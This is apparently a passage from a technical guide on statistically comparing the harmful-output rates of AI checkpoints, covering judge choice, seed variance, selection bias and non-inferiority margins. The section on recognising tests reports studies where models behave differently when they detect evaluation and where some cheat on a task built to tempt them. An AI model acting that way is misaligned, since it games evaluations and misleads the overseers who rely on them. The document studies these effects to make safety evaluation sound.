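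Four commercial models produced 1,448 pairs of answers. GPT-4o labelled them first, then GPT-5.5 labelled them again using the same scoring rules and harm threshold.

| Judge | Harmful when answering in English | Harmful when answering in the page's language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 57.4% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 54.1% | 5.4 points |

Both judges found more harm when models answered in the page's language, so the main conclusion held. The pattern by language also held, with increases in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and a decrease in Swahili, but the gap shrank by about a quarter.

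The two judges agreed on 93.3% of the labels, but using GPT-5.5 as the judge lowered the measured harmful rate by 1.6 points in one condition and 3.3 in the other. The difference between these reductions, 1.7 points, is more than three times the gap between A and B. A 7-point effect can survive a shift of that size, which would overwhelm a half-point effect. The comparison with A and B is rough, because about half of all answers here were harmful and the conditions differed in language, which may affect judges more than a change of checkpoint does.

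Both judges also came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. The researchers had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label some of the answers in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Its agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 73% to 86% across the four languages, and it labelled fewer answers harmful in each. The check did not include matching answers in English, so it can't show whether the gap would have remained with Gemini as the judge.

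Changing the judge does not help if the label leaves out something important. Garbled answers and replies that misunderstand the request both count as harmless. An automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers labelled harmless, from four small models, classed only 40% as real refusals. Another 51.5% either gave the language as the reason for not answering or were unusable. A checkpoint damaged by training could therefore have a lower harmful-output rate than its predecessor just because it understands less.

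### Differences in the test infrastructure

The computers that run a test can also bias a comparison towards one checkpoint. In a February 2026 study of infrastructure noise, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, with six settings for the limits on memory and processing power and everything else the same. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with the strictest ones.

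Part of the improvement came from fewer crashes. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict limits, 2.1% at three times the specified resources, and 0.5% without limits. Up to three times the resources, the success rate changed by no more than the noise, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible before. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests treating leads of under 3 points with scepticism until the developer has documented and matched the settings.

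In a test for rare harm, the effect of crashes depends mainly on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose 0.5% of A's runs and 5.8% of B's crash at random. If a crash counts as harmless, the measured rates are 1.99% and 1.41%, and the gap grows only from 0.50 to 0.58 points. If the evaluator counts every run without a confirmed safe answer as a failure, the rates become 2.5% and 7.2%, and B looks nearly three times as bad as A.

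Excluding crashed runs gives the right rates only if crashes are unrelated to harm. They probably are related in tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A refusal takes one step, but a harmful task may run long enough to hit a memory or time limit. Strict limits would then lower the measured rate of harm, and lower it more for the less efficient checkpoint.

Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. On one Terminal-Bench task, under the same memory limit, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis tools and run out of memory before writing any code, while others program the mathematics from scratch and finish.

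Mismatched settings occur in safety research. When Nawal and colleagues translated the web pages but not the requests, the harmful rate of Qwen-3.5-27B fell from 34.7% to 20.3%. But the runs with translated pages also had a context window four times as large and allowed longer pages and answers, so the researchers left this model out of their main comparison. An evaluator can avoid the problem by alternating runs of A and B on the same machines, which also evens out changes over the day. Anthropic staff noticed that scores drifted with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though they did not measure the effect.

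### Differences in recognising a test

A checkpoint may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and related models differ in how often this happens. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives these shares of audit transcripts in which recognition of a test appeared to shape what the model did:

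| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

To get these figures, Anthropic had an investigator examine each transcript with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The table counts transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means the evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice. As cheema complains, the shares don't show whether that choice made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

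As a worst case, suppose A recognises 35% of test prompts as tests and B recognises 43%, and neither ever gives a harmful answer to a prompt it recognises. If A's measured rate of harmful answers is 2.0%, its rate on unrecognised prompts is 2.0/0.65 = 3.1%. If B were exactly as harmful as A in use, it would score 3.1% × 0.57 = 1.75%. Better recognition of tests could then account for half of the measured gap between A and B. The real effect on simple harmful requests is probably smaller, since the audits used other kinds of scenario, and when recognising a test changes a model's choice, the new choice is not always safer.

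A small experiment shows that telling a model it is being tested can affect a model and its successor very differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of an agent behaviour benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating from 57% to 53% and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The gap between the two models was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

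Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing did. Naming the right objective and naming a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

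The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest shortfalls. If B guesses the purpose of a test more accurately than A does, it may score better without being any safer in use. An evaluator can check for this by running both checkpoints with and without a line that states the test's purpose. If the gap between the checkpoints changes, the original 0.5-point difference partly reflected how well each one understood the test.

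## A safer checkpoint and a safer training method

Suppose B came from a new training method, such as one with extra refusal examples, and a test with perfect labels and unlimited prompts shows that B is safer than A. That result is enough to choose a checkpoint for release, but it doesn't show that the method generally makes models safer. More prompts can settle which of the two checkpoints is safer. A developer who wants to use the method on the next model also needs repeated training runs to tell whether the method itself improves safety.

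A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The same method with another seed produces another model, with its own true harmful-output rate. A and B are therefore each a single sample from the models that their methods could have produced.

### Adding training runs to the variance

Let τ_A be the standard deviation of the true harmful-output rate across runs of A's method, and τ_B the same for B's. If the developer trains R models with each method and averages their rates, the variance that comes from training is divided by R:

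variance of the gap between methods = (τ_A² + τ_B²)/R + measurement variance.

If each run is tested on a separate set of n prompts, the measurement variance is [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(nR). Adding prompts reduces only this second term, so with one run per method and the same τ for both, the standard error is always at least √2 × τ.

### One hundred and fifty models from 25 data recipes

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for safety most thoroughly, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with a public collection of models that had only been through pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The collection covers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering that text), with three pretraining seeds for each. They ran the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow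 instructions and refuse harmful requests, twice on each of the 75 models, with the examples in a different order each time.

This produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and WildGuard, a judge model, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected the correlation for noise in the answers.

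| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run fail on almost the same prompts. A new pretraining run noticeably changes which prompts a model fails on, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The order of the three averages was the same in all 25 recipes.

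Repeating the pretraining seed does not reproduce the weak spots. The researchers pretrained one model two more times with its original seed, and the models from these runs correlated at only 0.844. The rounding differences that can change a finished model's answers also affect training. In a separate check, the weights of same-seed runs differed from the first training step onward.

These shifting weak spots also bias any test built from an earlier model's failures. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often made one model fail and scored that model on fresh answers. A model from another pretraining run of the same recipe still failed about 7% less often on those prompts.

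The data recipe matters much more for how often a model fails overall. After a correction for the judge's errors, the recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the overall non-refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A correlation between two models can't show differences in this rate, because it stays at 1 if one model fails slightly more often than the other on every prompt.

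### What the spread means for two single models

In percentage points, on the judge's own scale, the standard deviations are:

- 3.5 between data recipes
- 2.7 between pretraining runs of one recipe
- 2.1 between post-training seeds
- 0.15 from answer noise.

Suppose we apply two post-training methods once each to the same pretrained model. If each method has a spread of 2.1 points, the gap between the two models has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²) = 3.0 points. Answer noise adds almost nothing to this, since each model has given 64,240 answers. A measured gap of 1 point would be nearly five standard errors when comparing these two checkpoints on these prompts, but only a third of a standard error when comparing the methods. The gap would have to be about 6 points to show a significant difference between the methods.

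If the methods also differ in pretraining, the spread of a single model is √(2.7² + 2.1²) = 3.4 points and the standard error of the gap rises to 4.9 points, about as large as a typical difference between two of the 25 recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the order by six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. The share was still 14.8% for recipes whose averages were at least 2 points apart.

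A large effect is detectable. For one data recipe, the researchers replaced the safety examples used in post-training with the same number from other public sources. The non-refusal rate, which they had expected to rise, fell from 49% to 25%, far more than a change of seed would explain.

These spreads can't be applied directly to A and B. They come from small models that fail far more often than leading systems do. WildGuard counted 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, but a human audit lowered that to 27.8%. The same correction would roughly halve the spreads, reducing the 3.0-point spread to about 1.6 points. A non-refusal may also be harmless.

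A side experiment in the same paper had failure rates a little closer to A's. The researchers post-trained another one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, and changed only the order of the examples in the last stage. On StrongReject, three orders gave failure rates of 8.8%, 10.1% and 11.7%, while an exact repeat of the first gave 9.1%. The standard deviation across the three orders is about 1.5 points, or 14% of the average rate. If the same proportion held at A's rate of 2.0%, τ would be about 0.3 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the proportion may differ when harm is rarer. But a τ of 0.3 would be enough to matter, because a gap of 0.5 points would have a standard error of 0.42 points even with unlimited prompts.

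### Training seeds and sampling seeds

Fine-tuning, in which a user or company trains a finished model further on their own data, also gives different results with different seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds per setting and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A further set of runs used answers that one of the models had written. They tested all 150 resulting checkpoints on 440 harmful requests.

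Fraser and colleagues found the widest spread in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this may be answer noise, but scores also varied at temperature zero, where they attribute the variation to the training seed. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, so that conclusion is reliable. Temperature had a smaller effect on the Llama models, and a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have got its direction wrong. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

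*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes on Qwen3-8B, a larger model. Between seeds, the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers differed by up to 2.3 points, and the share of harmless requests refused in one test differed by up to 8 points. These are the largest differences across about 35 comparisons, so typical differences are smaller. Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

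Papers also use "seed" for the random numbers that a finished model uses to write its answers. *The Instability of Safety* varied these sampling seeds. It gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got answers that did not all have the same label (refusal, partial help or full compliance).

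Answer noise is much easier to deal with than the variation between training runs, though it may look worse, because changes on individual prompts largely cancel in the average. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied in 5.9% of its answers. At that rate, the standard error from answer noise is at most 0.8 points for a single pass through all 876 prompts. Repeated answers reduce this error further, but they don't reduce the variation from the training seed, because every answer comes from the same trained model.

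### Equal checkpoints that respond differently to more training

Developers often compare checkpoints halfway through training to decide which one to develop further. Checkpoints with equal harmful-output rates at that point may diverge later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly trained model into six branches. They trained each branch on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens, about 1% of the training so far, and then gave all six identical post-training.

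After the first stage of post-training, which teaches by example, the six branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions. The next stage trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen mainly for helpfulness. The refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 32.2 points in the branch previously trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch previously trained on safety text.

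The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds, so its standard error is 0.9/√3 = 0.5 points and it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the branches split off ten times later in training, the difference was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. This difference is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

The three seeds cover only the stages after the branches were trained on different texts, so the experiment shows that these particular branches respond differently but is weaker evidence about the general effect of safety text. A repeat on a second family of models did find a difference in the same direction. The result also concerns refusals more than harm. The safety branch refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

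### How many training runs a comparison needs

With unlimited prompts, the formula for 80% power at the 5% level is the same as before, with training variance in place of sampling variance:

R = 7.85 × (τ_A² + τ_B²)/δ².

This gives slightly too few runs when R is small, because the developer has to estimate τ from the same runs. With three runs per method, for example, a significant gap must exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table allows for this and assumes that both methods have the same τ.

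| Spread between runs (τ) | Runs per method to detect a 0.5-point gap | Smallest gap that three runs per method can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3 | 0.3 points |
| 0.3 points | 7 | 0.9 points |
| 1.0 points | 64 | 3.1 points |
| 2.1 points | 280 | 6.4 points |

Ordinary measurement error raises the number of runs needed. If τ is 0.3 points and each run is tested on its own set of 2,000 prompts, comparing the training methods behind A and B takes about 12 runs per method.

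Three runs per method are enough to detect a large effect. *DACE* (2026) compares its own safety training with an earlier method, MAGIC, using three seeds for each on a seven-billion-parameter model. The success rates of one kind of attack differed by 12.83 points, or about 13 standard errors, with standard deviations of 1.55 points for MAGIC and 0.70 for DACE. The paper treats the much smaller differences in following instructions and answering harmless requests as seed noise.

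When comparing training methods, the sample size is the number of training runs, however many times the evaluator tests each one. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators with and without a small share of unsafe pictures in the training data, using five training seeds per group, and measured each model's rate of unsafe images with five generation seeds. For the models trained without unsafe pictures, the 95% interval runs from 16.7% to 18.8%, which matches the width obtained by treating the 25 measurements as independent. But the training seed explains 55% of their variance, and the group had only five training runs. An interval that allowed for this would be at least two and a half times as wide. It would probably still lie below the other group's interval, which starts at 21.5%, so the paper's conclusion would still hold.

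Using the same training seeds for both methods can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed, just as using the same prompts for two checkpoints can reduce the number of prompts. Lu and colleagues also trained the web and safety branches on arithmetic by reinforcement learning. The drop in refusals varied across seeds by 2.8 points for one branch and 3.3 for the other, but the difference between the branches varied by only 1.0. With unrelated seeds, that difference would have varied by about 4.3. In their main experiment, sharing seeds did not help. A developer can check whether it helps by comparing how much the difference varies with shared seeds to how much it would vary with unrelated ones, though three seeds give only a rough answer.

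If a method changes pretraining, repeating only the later stages is not enough. With B pretraining runs and P post-training runs from each, the variance of a method's average rate is

2.7²/B + 2.1²/(B × P)

for the models that Chang and colleagues trained. One pretraining run with four post-training runs gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and three pretraining runs with one post-training run each give 2.0. Reaching 1 point takes at least eight pretraining runs, however often the developer repeats post-training.

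### When only one run is affordable

Pretraining one of these small models took about 745 GPU-hours, post-training took about 30, and generating and judging all the answers took about 2. If a method changes only post-training, the developer can repeat that stage with a small fraction of the compute used to train the model. Even when pretraining has to be repeated, these compute requirements and spreads make it worth doing about four post-training runs from each pretrained model. Leading systems are far larger, so a second full run may be infeasible.

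A developer with one run of each method can use τ from earlier models. If τ is 0.3 points for both methods, the gap has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.3 = 0.83 points to be significant, even with unlimited prompts. The 0.5-point gap between A and B would then support, at most, a claim about the checkpoints. Using an earlier τ assumes that the new method is as consistent as the old one, which may be wrong. In *No Safe Dose*, the standard deviation was 0.65 points with some unsafe pictures in the training data and 2.68 without them.

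Fluctuations within one run may give a rough idea of τ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation among the last checkpoints of a single pretraining run correlated closely with the variation between runs with different initial weights or data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Fluctuations within a run can therefore suggest which tests are noisy, but the two kinds of variation need not be equal in size, and the paper did not establish the link for rare harmful answers. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints doesn't remove the variation between runs, since those checkpoints all share whatever was unusual about their run.

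*SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents for simulated physical tasks, used a single seed because each run required a lot of resources. It notes that variation among its checkpoints does not measure variation between seeds. It also chose its best checkpoint on the same 32 tasks it used to report results, which tends to make that checkpoint look better than it is. *SHARD* (2026) did not have the resources to retrain its seven models, so it sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from the models it had already trained. It acknowledges that this does not replace retraining.

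*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed only when measurements inside the trial can bound the variation. It warns that one seed can't provide that bound on a noisy measure. Even a steady score within one trial doesn't show how much the next run's score would differ. When a result from one seed doesn't replicate, the paper advises checking whether a software library or script has changed before attributing the difference to the seed.

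If a developer does several runs of the new method, the fair measure of the method is the average of all the runs. Using only the safest run would bias the comparison. With a τ of 0.3 points, the best of five runs will on average be 0.35 points safer than a single run of an equally good method, which is most of the gap between A and B. Picking the safest run is still a sensible way to choose a checkpoint to release, provided the developer confirms the choice on fresh prompts.

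## What a measured gap permits one to conclude

People misread gaps between checkpoints even after careful testing. They treat a gap that is not statistically significant as proof that two checkpoints are equally safe, or assume that the measured size of a significant gap is accurate. They also forget that a developer often picks a checkpoint because it scored well. The resulting errors can be larger than the gap itself when the two checkpoints each answer a separate set of 2,000 prompts.

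### When a gap is not significant

When each checkpoint is tested on 2,000 separate prompts, the test usually misses B's improvement, so a result that is not significant is no evidence that A and B are equally safe. The test is just as likely to miss a regression of the same size. If A replaced B, the harmful-output rate would rise by a third, and the developer would usually find no significant difference.

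An interval helps prevent this mistake by showing which gaps are still plausible. The interval for A and B runs from −0.3 to 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice the measured 0.5. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains an extreme case. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-27B had the same measured rate of misaligned behaviour, but the 95% interval for the gap ran from −16.2 to +16.2 points. The paper is right not to claim a safety gap between them, but the data can't show that they are equally safe either.

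### When a significant gap is too large

In the same test, a gap in B's favour has to be above about 0.81 points to be significant, so any significant gap in B's favour is at least 1.6 times the true gap of 0.5. The statisticians Gelman and Carlin made this argument in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). They recommend asking, for any planned test, how much a significant result would exaggerate the true effect on average and how often it would point in the wrong direction.

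| True gap | Prompts per checkpoint | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10,800 | 80% | 0.56 points | almost none |
| 0.5 points | 2,000 | 23% | 1.05 points | 0.3% |
| 0.1 points | 2,000 | 6% | 1.0 points | 25% |

In the last row, A's rate is 2.0% and B's is 1.9%. A significant result then exaggerates the gap about tenfold, and one time in four it gets the direction of the gap wrong. Testing at the 5% level does not prevent this, because it limits false alarms only when there is no gap. Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ by much less than one percentage point, so if a test of 2,000 prompts finds a gap that large between them, the evaluator should suspect that much of it is luck.

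Dropping the significance test and adopting every change that looks like an improvement doesn't solve the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by one standard error. The measurement will still show an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement error averages 1.53 standard errors. For A and B, one standard error is 0.415 points, so a checkpoint that is 0.415 points worse would look 0.22 points better, on average, in the cases where the developer adopted it.

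### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 2,000 separate prompts each, and all ten have a true rate of 2.0%. The lowest of ten values from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The standard error here is 0.31 percentage points, so the lowest measured rate will average about 1.5%. B's 30 harmful answers are therefore what one would expect from the best-scoring of ten checkpoints that are no safer than A.

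A release rule that accepts the first checkpoint to pass has the same weakness. If passing means 30 or fewer harmful answers, a checkpoint with a true rate of 2.0% passes about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten such checkpoints passes is nearly half. This is why nostalgebraist's suspicion about Anthropic's snapshots matters, since judging a pass requires knowing how many snapshots were tested.

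Giving all ten checkpoints the same prompts reduces the bias, because luck in the choice of prompts then affects them all similarly. If each pair disagrees on 1% of prompts, the best-scoring one will look about 0.24 points safer than average instead of 0.48.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, alongside A, and report only the new result. If all the checkpoints are equally safe, the lead will disappear on average. The fresh test involves one comparison, so it needs no correction for the other nine. But the prompts can be used this way only once, because a developer who rejects the chosen checkpoint and then tests the runner-up on the same prompts is selecting again.

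When no fresh test is possible, the evaluator can estimate the bias by resampling. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the test tasks and ranking all the models again. This shows how much picking the top scorer inflates its score, and how often each model takes each place. The paper then groups models into tiers. Ten neighbouring checkpoints may all belong in a single tier.

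### Shrinking a gap towards a prior

Selection is still useful if the checkpoints really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a simple rule for how much of the winner's lead to believe:

expected true lead = h² × measured lead,

where both leads are over the average candidate and h² is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from true differences.

Suppose the ten true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around 2.0%. With a sampling error of 0.313 points, h² is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.313²) = 0.48. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate will measure 0.67 points below the mean, but its true rate will be 0.32 points below it. The developer has found a safer checkpoint, but about half of the measured difference is luck. The evaluator can estimate the true variance by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the ten measured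 rates, though ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate.

The same calculation works for a single pair if the developer has a prior, such as a record of earlier gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. If those true gaps were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best estimate of the gap between A and B is

0.5 × 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.415²) = 0.17 points.

The probability that B is safer is then about 76%, down from 88% under the implausible prior that treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration on average if the prior fits. If B came from an unusually large change in training, a prior based on a record of small changes would shrink its gap too much.

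### Correcting for many comparisons

If ten checkpoints are equally safe and an evaluator tests all 45 pairs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 63%. Comparing two checkpoints in every combination of 16 policy areas and seven languages takes 112 tests, about six of which would be significant by chance if the two were equally safe.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With 45 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0011. For checkpoints near 2.0% with 2,000 separate prompts each, that requires a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.87 for a single test.

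Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, presents a software library for such tests and applies it to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models form 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B, by 1.3 points
- Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B, by 1.0 points
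- Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o, by 0.8 points.

All three gaps have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, so none is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

The result doesn't show that those models are tied. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the nine models as if they had answered separate questions. He notes that a paired test would probably find fewer doubtful gaps. If the models' scores had a correlation of one half, as Wang found on many ability tests, all three gaps would remain significant after the correction. It is also unclear whether every score came from the same test setup, and no correction can fix a difference in setup.

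A correction for multiple tests should count every test the evaluator ran, including any that don't appear in the report. A developer who cares about one comparison can avoid most of the resulting loss of statistical power by naming that comparison beforehand and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Looking before the test is finished

An evaluator who checks the p-value while answers are still coming in is also running many tests. With five equally spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. If the evaluator plans five looks in advance, requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each one brings that chance back to 5%.

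Some tests remain valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. In one such test, the evaluator runs both checkpoints on the same prompts and keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 whenever only A fails and by 0.5 whenever only B fails. If the checkpoints have equal failure rates, both outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. In that case, an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare B safer as soon as the score reaches 20.

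If the first eight discordant prompts all count against A, the score reaches 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which exceeds the threshold of 20, and the test can end. A final split of 15 to 5 gives a score of only 13.7, which is not enough unless the score passed 20 earlier. McNemar's test on the same split gives a p-value of 0.04. The sequential test has less power because it allows stopping at any time.

The same method works when the checkpoints answer separate prompts, provided that both answer at the same pace and each harmful answer is treated as a coin toss. Suppose the score is multiplied by 8/7 for each harmful answer from the first checkpoint and by 6/7 for each one from the second, which suits true harmful-answer rates of 2.0% and 1.5%. If the first checkpoint gives 40 harmful answers and the second gives 30, the score is only 2.

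### Showing that a checkpoint is not worse

Often a developer only needs B to be acceptably close to A in safety, for example because B is cheaper or more capable. A non-inferiority test checks this by reversing the usual assumption. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that B's harmful-output rate is higher than A's by at least the margin m, and the data have to rule that out. At the one-sided 5% level, they do so if the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase from A to B is below m.

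With 2,000 separate prompts each, the change from A to B is −0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −1.18 to 0.18. The data therefore show that B is not worse by the margin of 0.25 points or more, but not that it is safer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, at which the upper end would be 0.31 points and B would fail. The evaluator has to fix both the significance level and the margin in advance, because the conclusion depends on both.

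If both checkpoints have the same true rate p, 80% power at the one-sided 5% level requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/m² = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p)/m²

separate prompts per checkpoint. For p = 2.0% and a margin of 0.25 points, that is about 38,800. With shared prompts, the discordant share ψ replaces 2p(1 − p), so a share of 1% brings the number down to about 9,900. If the prompts come in families, the test needs a clustered standard error, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version for such data.

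The number also depends heavily on B's true rate. These figures are for separate prompts, with A at 2.0% and a margin of 0.25 points:

| B's true rate | Prompts per checkpoint for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3,800 |
| 2.0% | 38,800 |
| 2.1% | 110,000 |
| 2.25% or more | No number is enough |

If checkpoint B is safer, showing that it is not worse by 0.25 points takes about a third of the 10,800 prompts needed to show that it is safer. If B is slightly worse but still within that margin, showing that it is within the margin takes a very large number of prompts.

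An equivalence test must also rule out that B is better by more than the margin. The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests), which requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m. Developers rarely need this for safety, because a checkpoint that is safer than expected is not a problem. It is useful for changes that should not affect behaviour, such as running the same model on different hardware.

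### Who sets the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and says that people for whom errors are more serious should use a smaller one. The paper uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy, which is also the smallest difference its paired comparisons can detect, but the precision of a test has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable. With a margin of 2 points, checkpoint A's harmful-output rate could double and the difference would still be treated as unimportant.

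*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests whether speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller model draft its text, changes the model's safety. With a margin of 3 percentage points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed, and the other two concerned ability tests. For a checkpoint like A, however, the same margin would allow a rise from 2% to 5%. The paper's data could have supported a stricter test. In one phase, only 10 of 2,859 pairs of answers (0.35%) differed in their safety label, which would be enough for a margin of about 0.3 points if the pairs were independent.

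When a margin is chosen matters as much as its size. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a margin of 5 points before testing how far a model's accuracy falls when another model challenges its answers. The specially trained model passed, with an interval from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 6.1. The base model failed, with an interval from a fall of 13.5 points to a fall of 28.8. *PRISM* (2026) added a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its researchers had seen the main results. All five of its intervals fell within that margin, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory, because anyone who knows the results can choose a margin that fits them.

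Failing a non-inferiority test does not show that a model is worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026) evaluated an AI agent on 15 tasks, and four of six variants failed the test at a margin of 0.10 on the reward scale because their intervals were too wide. Two variants of one configuration differed from the baseline by −0.133 and +0.133. The paper rightly concludes that 15 tasks are too few.

A developer who wants to release B benefits from a generous margin, so there is a good case for having someone else set it or at least approve it. Kaur proposes that developers register the harm categories, the effects they want to detect and the decision criteria before testing, and that independent evaluators judge whether the design can support the claim. Whoever sets the margin can start by converting it into a number of harmful answers. Over a million requests like those in the test, a margin of 0.25 percentage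 points allows up to 2,500 additional harmful answers, which may be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions on making a weapon.

The harm from a missed regression can also determine how strong the evidence must be. Kaur defines L as the harm of deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm of an unnecessary delay, and would deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If "unsafe" means that B is worse than A by more than 0.25 points, the prior in which true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 points gives a 20% probability that B is unsafe before the test. After counts of 40 for A and 30 for B on separate prompts, the probability is about 4%, or odds of 1 to 23. The rule then allows deployment if a missed regression is ten times as bad as a delay, but not if it is a hundred times as bad. With 4,000 prompts for each model and the same measured gap, the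 odds would fall to about 1 to 120, and B would meet the stricter standard too.

Margins can also accumulate. If each new checkpoint only has to be within 0.25 points of the previous one, the harmful-output rate could rise from 2.0% to 4.0% over eight releases without a failed test. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference checkpoint prevents this.

### The audit of compressed language models

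Developers who compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits often describe the result as nearly lossless, which is a claim of equivalence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, August 2026) examined 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors, and excluded one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a figure taken from their own results. None released per-question results for the tasks in the claim, so no outsider could run a paired test.

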